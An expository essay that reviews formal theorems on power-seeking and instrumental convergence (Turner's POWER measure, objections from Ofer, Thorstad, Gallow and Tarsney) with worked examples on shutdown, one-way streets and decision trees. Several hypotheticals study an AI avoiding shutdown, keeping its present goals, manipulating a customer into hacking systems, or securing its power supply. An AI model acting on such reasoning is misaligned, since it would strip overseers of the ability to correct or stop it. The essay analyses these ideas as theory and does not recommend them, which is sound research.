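Of the 100,000 complete conversations, the opening message permanently rules out all but 10,000, and the next message leaves 1,000, whichever messages the chatbot picks. The branches after every opening have the same shape, and IID rewards have the same distribution in every state, so every opening leaves the same POWER at every discount rate.

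For other distributions of goals, the vote over reshufflings is tied, as it was between cakes with separate endings. Here, each text that begins with opening A swaps rewards with the text that has opening B and the same continuation. Proposition 6.9 applies in both directions, so it also guarantees only a tie.

The equality holds only between texts of the same length. With uniform rewards, a farsighted chatbot has POWER of about 0.9999 after one message, 0.909 after four and 0.5 once the conversation is complete. It can't slow this decline, because every message brings the end one step closer, whatever it says. In an endless conversation, the tree looks the same from every text, so POWER never changes. Turner pointed out that such a tree requires infinitely many states, whereas Turner and colleagues assume a finite number. Ofer replied that a finite tree is enough if the agent stays forever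 in the ending it reaches.

Unlike a one-step bandit, this problem has many steps, the opening affects everything that follows, and for some goals the best opening changes with the discount rate. Each opening closes some branches, but this creates no incentive because they all leave equally large sets open. In the fork, shutdown stood out because the other two moves left the agent with more options.

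If the customer's replies are random, the tie is exact only when the randomness has the same form after every message. Suppose a chatbot has two messages to choose from, rewards are uniform, and only the next step counts. Its POWER is 2/3 if it can predict the customer's replies. If the customer answers each message in one of two equally likely ways, the chatbot can only choose between two averages, and its POWER falls to 37/60 (about 0.617). A message that makes the customer more predictable would therefore raise POWER a little, even in a channel that nobody can shut off.

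### One goal or most goals

Ofer took the equality as a sign that POWER with IID rewards fails to match the ordinary idea of power in complex environments. He argued that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Suppose its reward is the money the customer pays over a long period. Some message might start a process that takes over most of the world's connected computers and secures those payments. If such a message exists, an optimal policy either sends it or does at least as well by other means.

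Turner replied that this is true of every possible message, so it doesn't show what optimal agents tend to do. He took instrumental convergence to be a claim about most reward functions, and Ofer had described only one such function. The claim also doesn't hold automatically whenever an agent is very capable or its surroundings are complicated. Optimal agents are as capable as any agent can be, yet in this model they have no common tendency.

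Part of the disagreement came from the word "state". Ofer said he was picturing an Earth-like world in which the state gives the position of every atom, and the chatbot's text appears as if by magic, with no computer to switch off. If every sequence of messages leaves the atoms in a different arrangement, the states still form a regular tree. Turner answered that this is the same problem with the states renamed, because the agent still only fills a row of slots with strings, one after another. Renaming states can't change the share of reward functions that favours an action. If most goals favoured taking over the world in the Earth-like version, most goals would also have to favour certain strings in the strings-only version, which he thought absurd.

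He also asked what risks this agent could face, since nothing people do affects its ability to write. Ofer described a chatbot that gets the customer to start a process that hacks a bank, so that enormous payments appear to arrive. An employee notices and shuts down the compromised system, and the payments stop. The chatbot loses reward even though it can still send messages.

I think Ofer and Turner were both right about the claims they were defending. Ofer's example shows that constant POWER does not guarantee safety, because the best policy for a particular goal may still seize control. Turner's argument shows that counting over all reward functions gives no reason to expect it to, because for every goal that favours the message that hacks the customer over "Good morning", a reshuffled goal favours "Good morning".

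### Which goals to count

Ofer also objected to counting all reward functions equally. He wanted to weight each one by the probability that we will encounter an AI pursuing it, and he expected simple reward functions to be more likely than arbitrary ones. An arbitrary reward function over texts of 30 yes-or-no messages needs a separate entry for each of more than a billion possible texts, so nobody is likely to give a salesbot such a goal.

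Turner accepted that POWER can be defined using a distribution weighted towards simple goals. He doubted that this would produce a tendency in the text channel, and said it was up to Ofer to show that it does.

The exchange of A and B puts a loose limit on how lopsided such a distribution can be. If a short program computes a goal that favours A, then the same program plus an instruction to exchange A and B computes a goal that favours B. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of program length halves a goal's weight. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the total weight on one side can be at most about a million times the weight on the other. This allows a very strong tendency in either direction, so it doesn't settle the argument. (Turner used similar reasoning to show that power-seeking goals keep some weight under a preference for simplicity, and he admitted that the guaranteed amount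 was small.)

I think Ofer's best argument was that any environment can be given a log of the agent's actions that affects nothing, such as a blog that nobody reads. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so the map of states becomes a regular tree and POWER evens out. It would be very odd if adding such a log could remove an agent's reason to avoid shutdown.

Turner answered that the log makes no difference to goals that ignore it. If we carry the goals over from the original environment, none of them depends on the log, and the same share favours avoiding shutdown as before. The tendency disappears only if we draw new goals that can reward every possible log differently. He added that the log is peculiar because, unlike a security camera, it keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. Ofer replied that the log needn't be a separate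 object, because in any deterministic world where one can work out the past from the present, the state already contains a record of the agent's actions, though it can't distinguish actions with identical effects.

A small calculation shows how much depends on what the goals are about. A chatbot writes either "seize" or "greet", then one of four messages, so it can produce eight texts. The four messages each have a different effect on the world after "seize", but all have the same effect after "greet".

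| What the goals rate | Endings behind "seize" | Endings behind "greet" | Share for which "seize" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| the complete text | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| the state of the world | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

The shares assume a farsighted agent and no ties. The messages and their effects are the same in both rows. So Ofer's intuition can be correct for goals about the world, but only if some messages give more influence over the things those goals are about. That condition is a claim about the environment, and Turner was right that it needs its own argument. Tarsney concludes more generally that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals, and that this may limit how much instrumental convergence can predict.

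### If someone can cut the channel

Turner noted that the tree stops being regular once people can shut the chatbot off. In the ten-message menu, suppose one opening is so rude that the customer closes the window and the text never changes again. That opening now leads to one ending, while the other nine lead to 90,000 in total. For a farsighted chatbot whose goal gives every ending a different reward, the rude opening is best in one of 90,001 reshufflings, down from one in ten. Each of the other openings is best in about 11.1%.

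Ofer's question about the browser window matters because the figure goes back to one in ten if the program keeps adding the chatbot's messages to the text after the window has closed.

Even a slight risk changes these shares a lot. Suppose rewards are uniform and the customer has a one in 10,000 chance of closing the window after the rude opening. A farsighted chatbot then finds that opening best for about 1.1% of reward functions instead of 10%, although the risk lowers its POWER by only about 0.00005. With so many endings available, another opening nearly always leads to something almost as good, so a tiny risk is usually enough to make the other opening better. The choice also matters little, because a chatbot that takes the risk anyway loses at most 0.0001 per step on average.

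### Pixels and three kinds of goal

Turner gives an example that separates the effect of the environment from the effect of the goals. An agent sees a square image of black and white pixels and acts 50 times, flipping one pixel each time. But if it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions don't change the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control until the end.

With a two-by-two-pixel screen, the agent has four actions at each step and 49 steps left after its first move. How strongly goals favour survival depends on what they assign value to.

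**The sequence of images.** A dead agent sees one sequence, while a living one can produce 4⁴⁹ of them, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹. The counting argument from the commit-or-wait example applies here with 4⁴⁹ exchanges instead of two, one for each sequence that a living agent can produce. If no two sequences have the same rating, pixel 2 is better than pixel 1 in exactly

$$\frac{4^{49}}{4^{49}+1}$$

of the reshufflings. On a screen of 100 by 100 pixels the agent has 10,000 actions at each step, so the fraction is 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1).

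Death isn't essential to this result. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 on the large screen merely restricts the agent to pixels 1 and 2 from then on. It can still produce 2⁴⁹ sequences, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The set behind pixel 2 contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of this smaller set, so the preference for keeping full control is still overwhelming. (Turner gives 10¹⁸² copies, which is slightly too many because he rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴.)

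A goal can also rate actions and images together. A dead agent can still choose pixel 3 or pixel 4 at each step, and such a goal can rate those choices differently even though the image doesn't change. Each first move therefore has 4⁴⁹ possible histories. The vote between pixel 1 and pixel 2 is even because each history that begins with pixel 1 can swap ratings with the one that differs only in beginning with pixel 2. If no two histories have the same rating, each side gets exactly half. Turner says that optimal behaviour for such goals will tend to look like "random twitching".

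This case is like the text channel, because the record of actions keeps growing whether or not the actions achieve anything. Turner notes that including the agent's last action in what it sees turns goals over images into goals of this kind. A strip at the bottom of the screen showing the last action would therefore be enough to remove the tendency, provided that goals could depend on what the strip shows.

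**States.** In this version, the example is an ordinary MDP whose states record the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state for ever, so only that state affects the average reward. Death leads to one final state, and Turner counts 2⁴ = 16 for a living agent, one for each possible image. The exchange is the same as for sequences, but the death state can be exchanged with only 16 others, so survival is better in 16/17 of the reshufflings, or about 94%.

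Turner's figure is right if the agent may also leave the image unchanged. If it must flip a pixel at every step, the share is 8/9, or about 89%. Each flip switches the number of black pixels between odd and even, so after a fixed number of flips the agent can reach only half of the images.

| What the goals rate (two-by-two screen) | Options after pixel 1 | Options after pixel 2 | Share favouring survival | Turner's verdict |
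|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions and images together | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 | no tendency |
| the sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) | strong |
| the final state | 1 | 16 (or 8) | 16/17 (or 8/9) | moderate |

Turner attributes the gap between the last two rows to the structure of reward functions. Only the final image matters under average reward, and there are far fewer final images than ways of reaching them. He infers that an agent with a randomly chosen goal over whole sequences might be far more dangerous than one with a randomly chosen reward function.

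The word "moderate" fits the small screen better than it fits goals about states in general. On the large screen, 49 further flips can produce about 10¹³³ different final images, so survival is better for all but about one in 10¹³³ reshufflings of a reward function over states. That is a weaker tendency than all but one in 10¹⁹⁶, but no experiment could detect the difference.

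## Worlds where most goals favour the move that closes options

In the text channel, every message permanently rules out some conversations, yet equally many goals favour each opening message. In other worlds, most goals favour the move that closes options and leaves the agent with less POWER, even though the agent is patient and can't undo its moves.

### A car in a one-way street

Ofer also gave the simplest example of this, a car on a one-way street. At each place the car can park or drive on, but it can't go back. Suppose there are four places, A, B, C and D, where D is a terminal state that could stand for shutdown. As before, rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

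A farsighted agent at A can settle in the best of four places, so its POWER is 4/5. Driving on rules out A for good and leaves the best of three places, so POWER falls to 3/4. But an agent that knows its goal should park at A only if A has the highest of the four rewards. A quarter of reward functions meet that condition, and the other three quarters favour driving on.

| The agent is at | POWER there | POWER after driving on | Share favouring driving on |
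|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row is the two-state example of an agent that can stay on or switch itself off. The share at A doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways and A gets the highest in six of them.

Patience makes the tendency stronger. As in the commit-or-wait example, the share favouring driving on equals the average value of driving on. For a discounting agent at A this is

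$$\mathbb P(\text{drive on})=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{6}+\frac{\gamma^2}{24}+\frac{\gamma^3}{24}$$

which is 50% at γ = 0, about 60% at γ = 0.5 and about 71% at γ = 0.9.

Turner replied, also correctly, that agents maximising average reward still tend not to end up in the last state, even though they tend to move on along the way. Most goals favour driving towards shutdown from A and from B, but D is the best place for only one quarter of reward functions (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2), so most favour parking before the car gets there.

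Theorem 6.13 predicts that the car will leave A. Exchanging A with B shows that the outcomes B, C and D contain a copy of the outcome A, so most goals are best served somewhere other than A, and the agent can get there only by driving on. The same kind of exchange explains why agents avoid shutdown in the fork. However, the fork's first moves lead to separate sets of outcomes, whereas an agent that waits at A can still reach everything it could reach from B. A therefore has more POWER than B, but the only extra option is A itself, which is best for few goals.

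### A detour for most goals

The careers example showed that one action can give more POWER than another and still be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues give a numerical example of this in an appendix. Going north leads to a state with farsighted POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to one with 2/3, but going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The one-way street gives the same figures if the car arrives by a side road that leads to both B and C and has no parking. Entering at B leaves three places to park, and entering at C leaves two. If B has the highest reward of the three, the car should enter there. Otherwise it should go straight to C, because driving past B takes an extra step.

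Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the probability of being optimal reflects a median, while POWER reflects a mean. For each reward function, take the total reward from entering at B and subtract the total from entering at C. At γ = 0.99 the differences are as follows:

| Better entrance | Share of reward functions | Average difference in total reward |
|---|---|---|
| B | about 1/3 | +25 |
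| C | about 2/3 | −0.37 |

The median difference is slightly below zero, so C is the better entrance for most goals. If an agent knows it has one of these goals, entering at B only adds a short detour. The mean is about +8.1, because an agent that wanted B and entered at C can never go back. An agent that has to choose before learning its goal should therefore enter at B.

The mismatch also doesn't depend on rewards being uniformly distributed. Every long-run outcome available from C is also available from B, so B has at least as much farsighted POWER as C under any distribution of goals. Yet for any three different rewards, a patient enough agent enters at C in two thirds of the ways of assigning them to B, C and D.

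### When "game over" is many states

In the street, the map itself made most goals give up POWER. In the fork, one can get a similar result by changing only how the model describes shutdown. Suppose ∅ is really several terminal states, each of which the agent can choose to enter from the start. In the farsighted limit, the share of reward functions for which some form of shutdown is best rises quickly:

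| Number of shutdown states | Share favouring shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 56.0% |
| 10 | 76.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

So four distinguishable ways of being off are enough to reverse the result about shutdown. The same could happen in Pac-Man. Turner considers the suggestion that the screen after death by the red ghost is actually "5 googolplex different terminal states" (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He agrees that optimal policies would then tend to die immediately, because dying would make so many terminal states available.

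Splitting ∅ has the opposite effect if the agent can't control which shutdown state it enters. If shutdown leads at random to one of very many terminal states, it is worth close to the average reward of 1/2 under almost every reward function, so it is best only when both rooms are worth less than that. The share of reward functions for which shutdown is best falls from 23.5% to about 9.4%.

Turner once accepted that such modelling decisions are subjective, but in *MDPs are not subjective* he argues that this was a mistake. Anyone who trains an agent has to choose how to encode its observations, such as camera images or game screens, and its actions, such as numbers sent to its motors. If the next observation depends only on the present one and the latest action, these two encodings and the dynamics of the task fix the MDP. The suggestion about the red ghost is then a factual claim about the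 encoding, and it is false for any ordinary version of Pac-Man. The suggestion also implies that a reward function could assign different rewards to all those endings.

The researcher Adam Shimi agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. He thought subjectivity remained because someone has to choose the interface. He proposed a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction then leads to a single ending, so moving away from the ghost no longer counts as seeking power. Shimi thought practical needs would limit the choice of interface. An agent with three states would play badly, which rules out his own version, and the need for a simple model rules out a googolplex of endings. He expected the encodings in between to have mostly similar implications for power.

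Turner answered that to predict what the agents we build will do, we start from the dynamics, then add beliefs about which encodings designers will use and which goals they will specify for each encoding. He wasn't claiming that there is one true architecture. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding rarely changes the result in practice, but he didn't claim that either.

Turner is right about a finished machine, since an observer can't change how many states it has by imagining more. Shimi's point applies earlier, when someone wants to know whether a planned system will resist shutdown. The encoding is still a design decision then, and the theorem's prediction can depend on it. This raises the question of whether a designer could use this dependence deliberately.

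### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the fork's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. He argues that a large enough Dreamland contains a copy of what the agent can do in either room, so by Proposition 6.9 most goals favour entering it, whatever the discount rate.

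The condition requires a state in Dreamland where the agent can stay, because in the left room it can settle at ℓ₁ for ever. Thorstad says only that each Dreamland state leads to every *other* state. On a literal reading, a dreaming agent must move at every step, so it can spend at most half its time in any one state. In that case, no relabelling can match settling at ℓ₁ with anything the agent can do in Dreamland, and the proposition doesn't apply, however large Dreamland is.

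If the agent can also stay where it is, the proposition does apply, and Dreamland needs only three states, one to match the entrance of a room and two to match the spots inside. The agent can then settle in any Dreamland state, so the farsighted shares are the ones in the table above. Dreamland is best for 56% of reward functions if it has four states and for 99.7% if it has a thousand.

Thorstad's conclusion mostly holds on the literal reading too, at least for patient agents. An agent that can't stay put can still alternate between its two favourite dream states. If the two highest rewards among all the dream states and the four spots in the rooms are both in Dreamland, nothing in the rooms can beat that. When Dreamland has 100 states and no rewards are tied, this happens in about 92% of reshufflings.

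Thorstad makes one mistaken claim about the original fork, that the proposition ranks shutdown below the left room at every discount rate. The proposition doesn't cover that comparison, for the same reason it doesn't cover shutdown against the right room. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal and left is not for eleven of the fork's 28 goals with two zeros, and the reverse holds for only five. A three-state Dreamland avoids this problem because one of its states matches the room's entrance. The dilemma he builds on Dreamland doesn't depend on the mistaken claim.

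A defender of the theorems faces a dilemma over an agent that knows about Dreamland. If the defender accepts that most agents would go in and count sheep, then designers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dream states are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the kind of counting that produced the shutdown result. Thorstad adds in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that we would then need a substantive account of how agents evaluate states, and would lose most of Turner and colleagues' results.

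On the first answer, Dreamland may be harder to build than it looks. The model assumes that the agent can never leave, which also means that nobody can ever switch it off. If a dreaming agent instead had a fixed nonzero chance of being switched off at each step, however small, it would eventually be switched off with certainty. In the farsighted limit, a Dreamland of a thousand states would then offer the same single outcome as ∅, and if agents in the two rooms could keep themselves running, the share of goals favouring Dreamland would drop from 99.7% back to 23.5%. An agent that strongly valued staying in Dreamland for ever would have a reason to secure its electricity supply first.

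The second answer is stronger, and it only requires us to stop counting every state separately. If goals treat all the dream states alike, we can count Dreamland as a single outcome and still count the other outcomes that goals distinguish. In the fork, this again gives 23.5% as the share of goals favouring Dreamland.

This reply requires the defender to explain why goals would distinguish r₁ from r₂ but not one sheep from another. That is easy to believe of a robot trained on what happens in a warehouse, but it is an assumption about goals and doesn't follow from the map of the world. Thorstad is therefore right that the count needs a substantive premise about what agents value, but wrong to suggest that little of the theory remains once one is added.

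### Pac-Man with a random ghost

Randomness can break the matching even when nobody disputes how to divide the world into states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in general terms, and Ofer gave a concrete case. Suppose at least one ghost in Pac-Man always moves at random, and the final screen shows where the ghosts were. A player who dies now stays on one particular screen for ever. A player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, because that depends on the ghosts, so every long-run outcome open to them is a mixture of screens. No relabelling turns one certain screen into a mixture, so the outcomes after surviving don't contain a copy of the outcome after dying. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply either, because it requires at least two screens that the player can reach with certainty.

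In a smaller example, dying leads to one ending and surviving leads to six others. If the survivor can pick any of the six, a farsighted agent finds surviving better for 6/7 of reward functions, or about 86%. If the survivor can only choose between two lotteries, each giving three of the six endings with equal probability, surviving is better for about 59% of reward functions.

That is still a majority, but it no longer holds for every set of reshufflings. Take the goals that give reward 1 to five of the seven endings and 0 to the other two, which can be arranged in 21 ways:

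| | Survivor picks an ending | Survivor picks a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving is strictly better | 6 | 6 |
| Dying is strictly better | 0 | 9 |
| Equally good | 15 | 6 |

In the nine arrangements where dying is the best move, dying has a reward of 1 and each lottery has an outcome with a reward of 0. These goals are easy to satisfy, and under them a certain reward is worth more than a choice between two gambles.

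Ofer concluded that the theorems generally don't apply to worlds with chance. That seems fair for worlds where randomness affects every step irregularly, but the exchange can still work if the randomness has the same form on both sides. Two actions match perfectly if they lead to identical lotteries over separate endings, and adding another lottery of the same kind to one action creates a surplus on that side.

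### Goals about features

In the theorems, a goal can assign a separate value to every state, but designers usually reward something they can observe, such as points scored or ore collected. Turner has examined what happens when goals can depend only on such *features*. The comparison then counts ways of reassigning values to features instead of states.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left, where there is a triangle, or right, where there are a circle and a star. The goal assigns a value to each shape, and blank squares are worth nothing. For any three values, going right is optimal in at least two thirds of the ways of assigning them to the shapes. If the goal instead assigns a value to each square separately, his theorems guarantee only that going right is optimal in at least half of the assignments. Restricting goals to shapes strengthens the guarantee in this case.

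It can also destroy the guarantee. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, and the goal is a weighted sum of the two:

| Direction | Coordinates the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| left | (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) |
| right | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |

The two sides have the same shape, so goals over states split evenly between them. But swapping the two coordinates can't change the sign of a weight. Whichever weight belongs to which coordinate, going right is best if both are positive, and going left is best if both are negative. So although the map is symmetric, no single direction is best in most orderings of every goal's weights.

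Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry between states to carry over to features. The condition is that relabelling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features first and then relabelling them. The shapes meet this condition, but the coordinates don't.

Even where a symmetry does carry over, the choice of features can weaken the tendency. Goals that depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead assign just two values, so they split evenly between favouring survival and favouring death. Goals that rated every state separately might favour survival by a thousand to one.

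## Decision trees with goals about final outcomes

Every model so far has been a Markov decision process, in which the agent collects reward step by step and can return to an earlier state. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and Tarsney both examine how far instrumental convergence holds without those features. Their agents move down a *decision tree*, a diagram of choices and chance events that branches until it reaches a final outcome. An agent assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*, and picks the course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. There is no discounting.

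Every choice in a decision tree is final, but it may still leave every outcome available. If two corridors lead to the same two exits, taking one corridor permanently rules out the other but leaves both exits available. Whether a choice rules out any outcomes therefore depends on whether the same outcomes reappear on several branches. Gallow and Tarsney differ on whether they do, and much of their disagreement follows from this.

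### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Her desires give a number to each "world", a complete way that history might go. He draws the numbers at random, subject to three conditions:

- the average is the same for every world;
- a number is as likely to exceed that average by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount;
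- the numbers for different worlds are independent.

A world is a complete history, so it includes what Sia did. This means two different actions can't result in the same world, and Sia may care about the action itself. Gallow defends this by noting that an agent who wants digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take over the world.

Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random, then in a one-off choice she is as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse, whatever the two actions do. If she has only these two options, we therefore can't predict which she will choose.

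### A sure outcome against two gambles

With three options, a bias can appear. Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain, or toss a coin between two other outcomes, or toss a coin between two more. All five utilities are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The sure outcome is best with probability

$$\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac23\approx 36.6\%$$

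and each gamble is best with probability 31.7%.

The sure outcome isn't better on average, but its utility varies more from goal to goal, as in the short-sighted agent's choice between two certain states and a gamble. It is also the worst of the three 36.6% of the time. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world W after action A. This is 1 for a sure outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. He proves that, with normal utilities, an action is more likely to be the best one the higher this number is, other things being equal.

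He also proves that each of n actions is best with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three actions. An action that spreads its probability over very many worlds has close to this minimum probability of being best when the other two actions have certain outcomes. Its expected utility is nearly always close to average, so it is best only when both certain outcomes are below average.

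Nothing happens after this choice, so no action gives more power over later events than another, and the bias can't come from keeping options open. The same was true of the bandit. The bias depends on how one draws the goals. The table compares the normal draw with two other kinds of goal, assuming that Sia picks at random between equally good options.

| Goals | Sure outcome chosen | Each gamble chosen |
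|---|---|---|
| five independent normal utilities | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| all outcomes worth 1 except one, worth 0 | 40% | 30% |
| all outcomes worth 0 except one, worth 1 | 20% | 40% |

The bias reverses in the last row because two gambles, each over two outcomes, offer more ways to include the only outcome that matters. Gallow's second condition excludes such goals because it requires very good outcomes to be as common as very bad ones.

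### First moves and whole plans

Sequential choices bring back the tendency to keep options open. In Gallow's example, each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. With five prizes and independent, identically distributed utilities, each prize is best for a fifth of goals, so waiting on the first day is right for 80% of goals.

The arithmetic is the same as for the one-way street, where parking left the car with more POWER because it could still drive on later. But taking a prize is final, so waiting leaves more choices here, and it also suits most goals.

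Gallow considers two accounts of how a rational agent handles such a tree. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, while a *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. The two choose alike in the prize game, but they can differ when someone has predicted the agent's behaviour. In one of Gallow's puzzles, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction and expects to end up with 9, whereas a resolute agent expects 99.

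A commenter on Gallow's forum draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), objected that Gallow's even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about which first moves are likely. In the prize game, "take the first prize" and "wait, then take the second" are each better than the other for half of all goals, yet waiting is the best first move for four goals in five. So even odds between any two plans don't imply even odds of surviving or gathering resources. Earlier in the same exchange, Gallow had said that plans for seeking power are subject to two competing biases, because there are more such plans but they leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias was stronger.

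His Russian roulette example contains both. Sia can take a safe option or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. Suppose that if she survives, she can stop or play once more. If all three plans had certain endings, playing would be the right first move for two thirds of goals. When the gambles are included and the utilities of all five endings are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the share is still about 64%. Gallow concludes that a bias towards having more choices later is not a bias towards self-preservation. The 64% figure depends on drawing utilities so that being dead is, on average, as good as being alive.

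The commenter also proposed a test in which neither bias applies. Sia adjusts a list of 1,000 numbers over a million steps, and an early action called "improve technology" makes each later adjustment ten times larger. Nothing is random, and the number of available actions stays the same. The commenter expected most goals to favour improving technology first.

Whether they do depends on Gallow's third condition, independence. In a one-step version, Sia can finish at −1 or 1 without the improvement and at −10 or 10 with it. If all four utilities are independent and identically distributed, the improvement is worthwhile for exactly half of goals. If −1 and 1 are so similar that every goal values them equally, Sia effectively chooses between one outcome and the better of two, and the share rises to two thirds. Another commenter objected to independence, saying we should expect similar worlds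 to have similar values. Powerful tools make distant outcomes reachable, but most of the reason to want them disappears if nearby outcomes are assumed to differ in value as much as distant ones.

### Keeping the same desires

Gallow finds a third bias, towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Changing her desires leads to one world, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two. If the worlds' utilities are independent and identically distributed, keeping her desires is best for two thirds of goals. This is the commit-or-wait example without discounting, because adopting the new desires commits her to a.

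The result doesn't hold in every tree. For example, Gallow describes a button that Sia wants to press even though pressing it changes what she wants. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Gallow's claim is instead about how many goals favour one branch of a tree when Sia evaluates both branches by her present desires.

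### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney assumes less about goals. His "random agent" draws its utilities from a distribution that is *symmetric*, in the sense described in the museum example, and *regular*, meaning that it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions. The distribution must also give probability zero to valuing all outcomes equally, because an agent that did so would in effect have no goals. Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be independent, or good outcomes to be as common as bad ones.

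He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence for a ranking of trees. For every distribution that meets his conditions, a random agent choosing between two trees must be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other (*weak*), more likely to choose it (*strict*), or certain to choose it (*absolute*).

Power, for Tarsney, is the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about from its place in the tree, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. He offers four ways of comparing ranges. *Inclusion* means that one range contains everything in the other and more. *Interiority* means that it extends beyond the other in every direction. The two *permuted* relations allow the outcomes to swap labels first, much as one set of options can contain a copy of another in the 2021 theorems. These small trees have three outcomes, x, y and z, with no ties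 between their utilities:

| Relation | More powerful tree | Less powerful tree | Share choosing more power | Grade Tarsney assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inclusion | x or y | x | 3/4 | strict |
| interiority | x, y or z | equal chances of all three | all | absolute |
| permuted inclusion | x or y | z | 2/3 | weak |
| permuted interiority | x, y or equal chances of all three | z 50%, x 40%, y 10% | at least 2/3 | strict |

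In the inclusion row, half of all agents prefer y to x, so they choose the larger menu. The rest are indifferent between the menus and pick either with equal probability.

Permuted inclusion gets only the weak grade because an extra option may not change which way any agent goes. In Tarsney's example, going up gives x, y and z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping x and y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But z has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the half of agents who prefer x to y go up and the other half go down.

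The grades for the permuted relations need a restriction that Tarsney leaves out. He allows any relabelling of the outcomes, while Turner and colleagues allow only exchanges in pairs. Two lotteries show why this matters:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Lottery 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Moving every probability one place along turns one lottery into the other, so Tarsney's definition gives them equal power. But agents who want only x prefer lottery 1, while agents who want only y or only z prefer lottery 2. If nearly all goals are of this kind, a random agent picks lottery 2 about two-thirds of the time, which contradicts even weak convergence. The problem disappears if probabilities may only be swapped in pairs, because the proof from the fork then still works. Every row of the first table satisfies this restriction.

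### Options that power cannot rank

Many pairs of trees stand in none of these relations. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do better, using two trees that with three outcomes look like this:

- *Rule one out*: choose an outcome to eliminate, and get each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- *Boost one*: choose an outcome to get with probability 3/5, and get each of the others with probability 1/5.

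If the agent's favourite outcome has utility 1, its least favourite 0 and the remaining one m, then ruling out the worst is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting the favourite is worth 3/5 + m/5. Ruling out the worst is therefore better exactly when m is above 1/3. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable would rule out the bad one, while an agent that cares about a single outcome would make that outcome likelier.

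With independent uniform utilities, m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds of agents prefer to rule out one outcome. Under other symmetric distributions, that share can be close to 0 or 1. One can still rank the trees with a single number. Tarsney considers finding the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes, then averaging over all the sets. Ruling out one outcome scores about 0.69 on this measure and boosting one scores 0.65, but the score doesn't help predict the choices of agents that prize a single outcome, who all choose the boost.

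The matching argument failed for the same sort of goals in Pac-Man with a random ghost. Both cases involve chance, and when an agent chooses between lotteries, its choice depends on how much more it values one outcome than another, as well as on the order in which it ranks them.

### Close to absolute power

Tarsney thinks power-seeking becomes predictable again when an agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal. Real agents will never have that much control, but he points out that expected utilities change continuously, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

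Suppose that an agent can get its chosen outcome with probability p, and that the other two share the remainder equally. Boosting one is the case p = 3/5. Compared with ruling one out, this control is better whenever m is below 2 − 1/p:

| Probability of getting the chosen outcome | Share preferring it to ruling one out (uniform utilities) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 | 100% |

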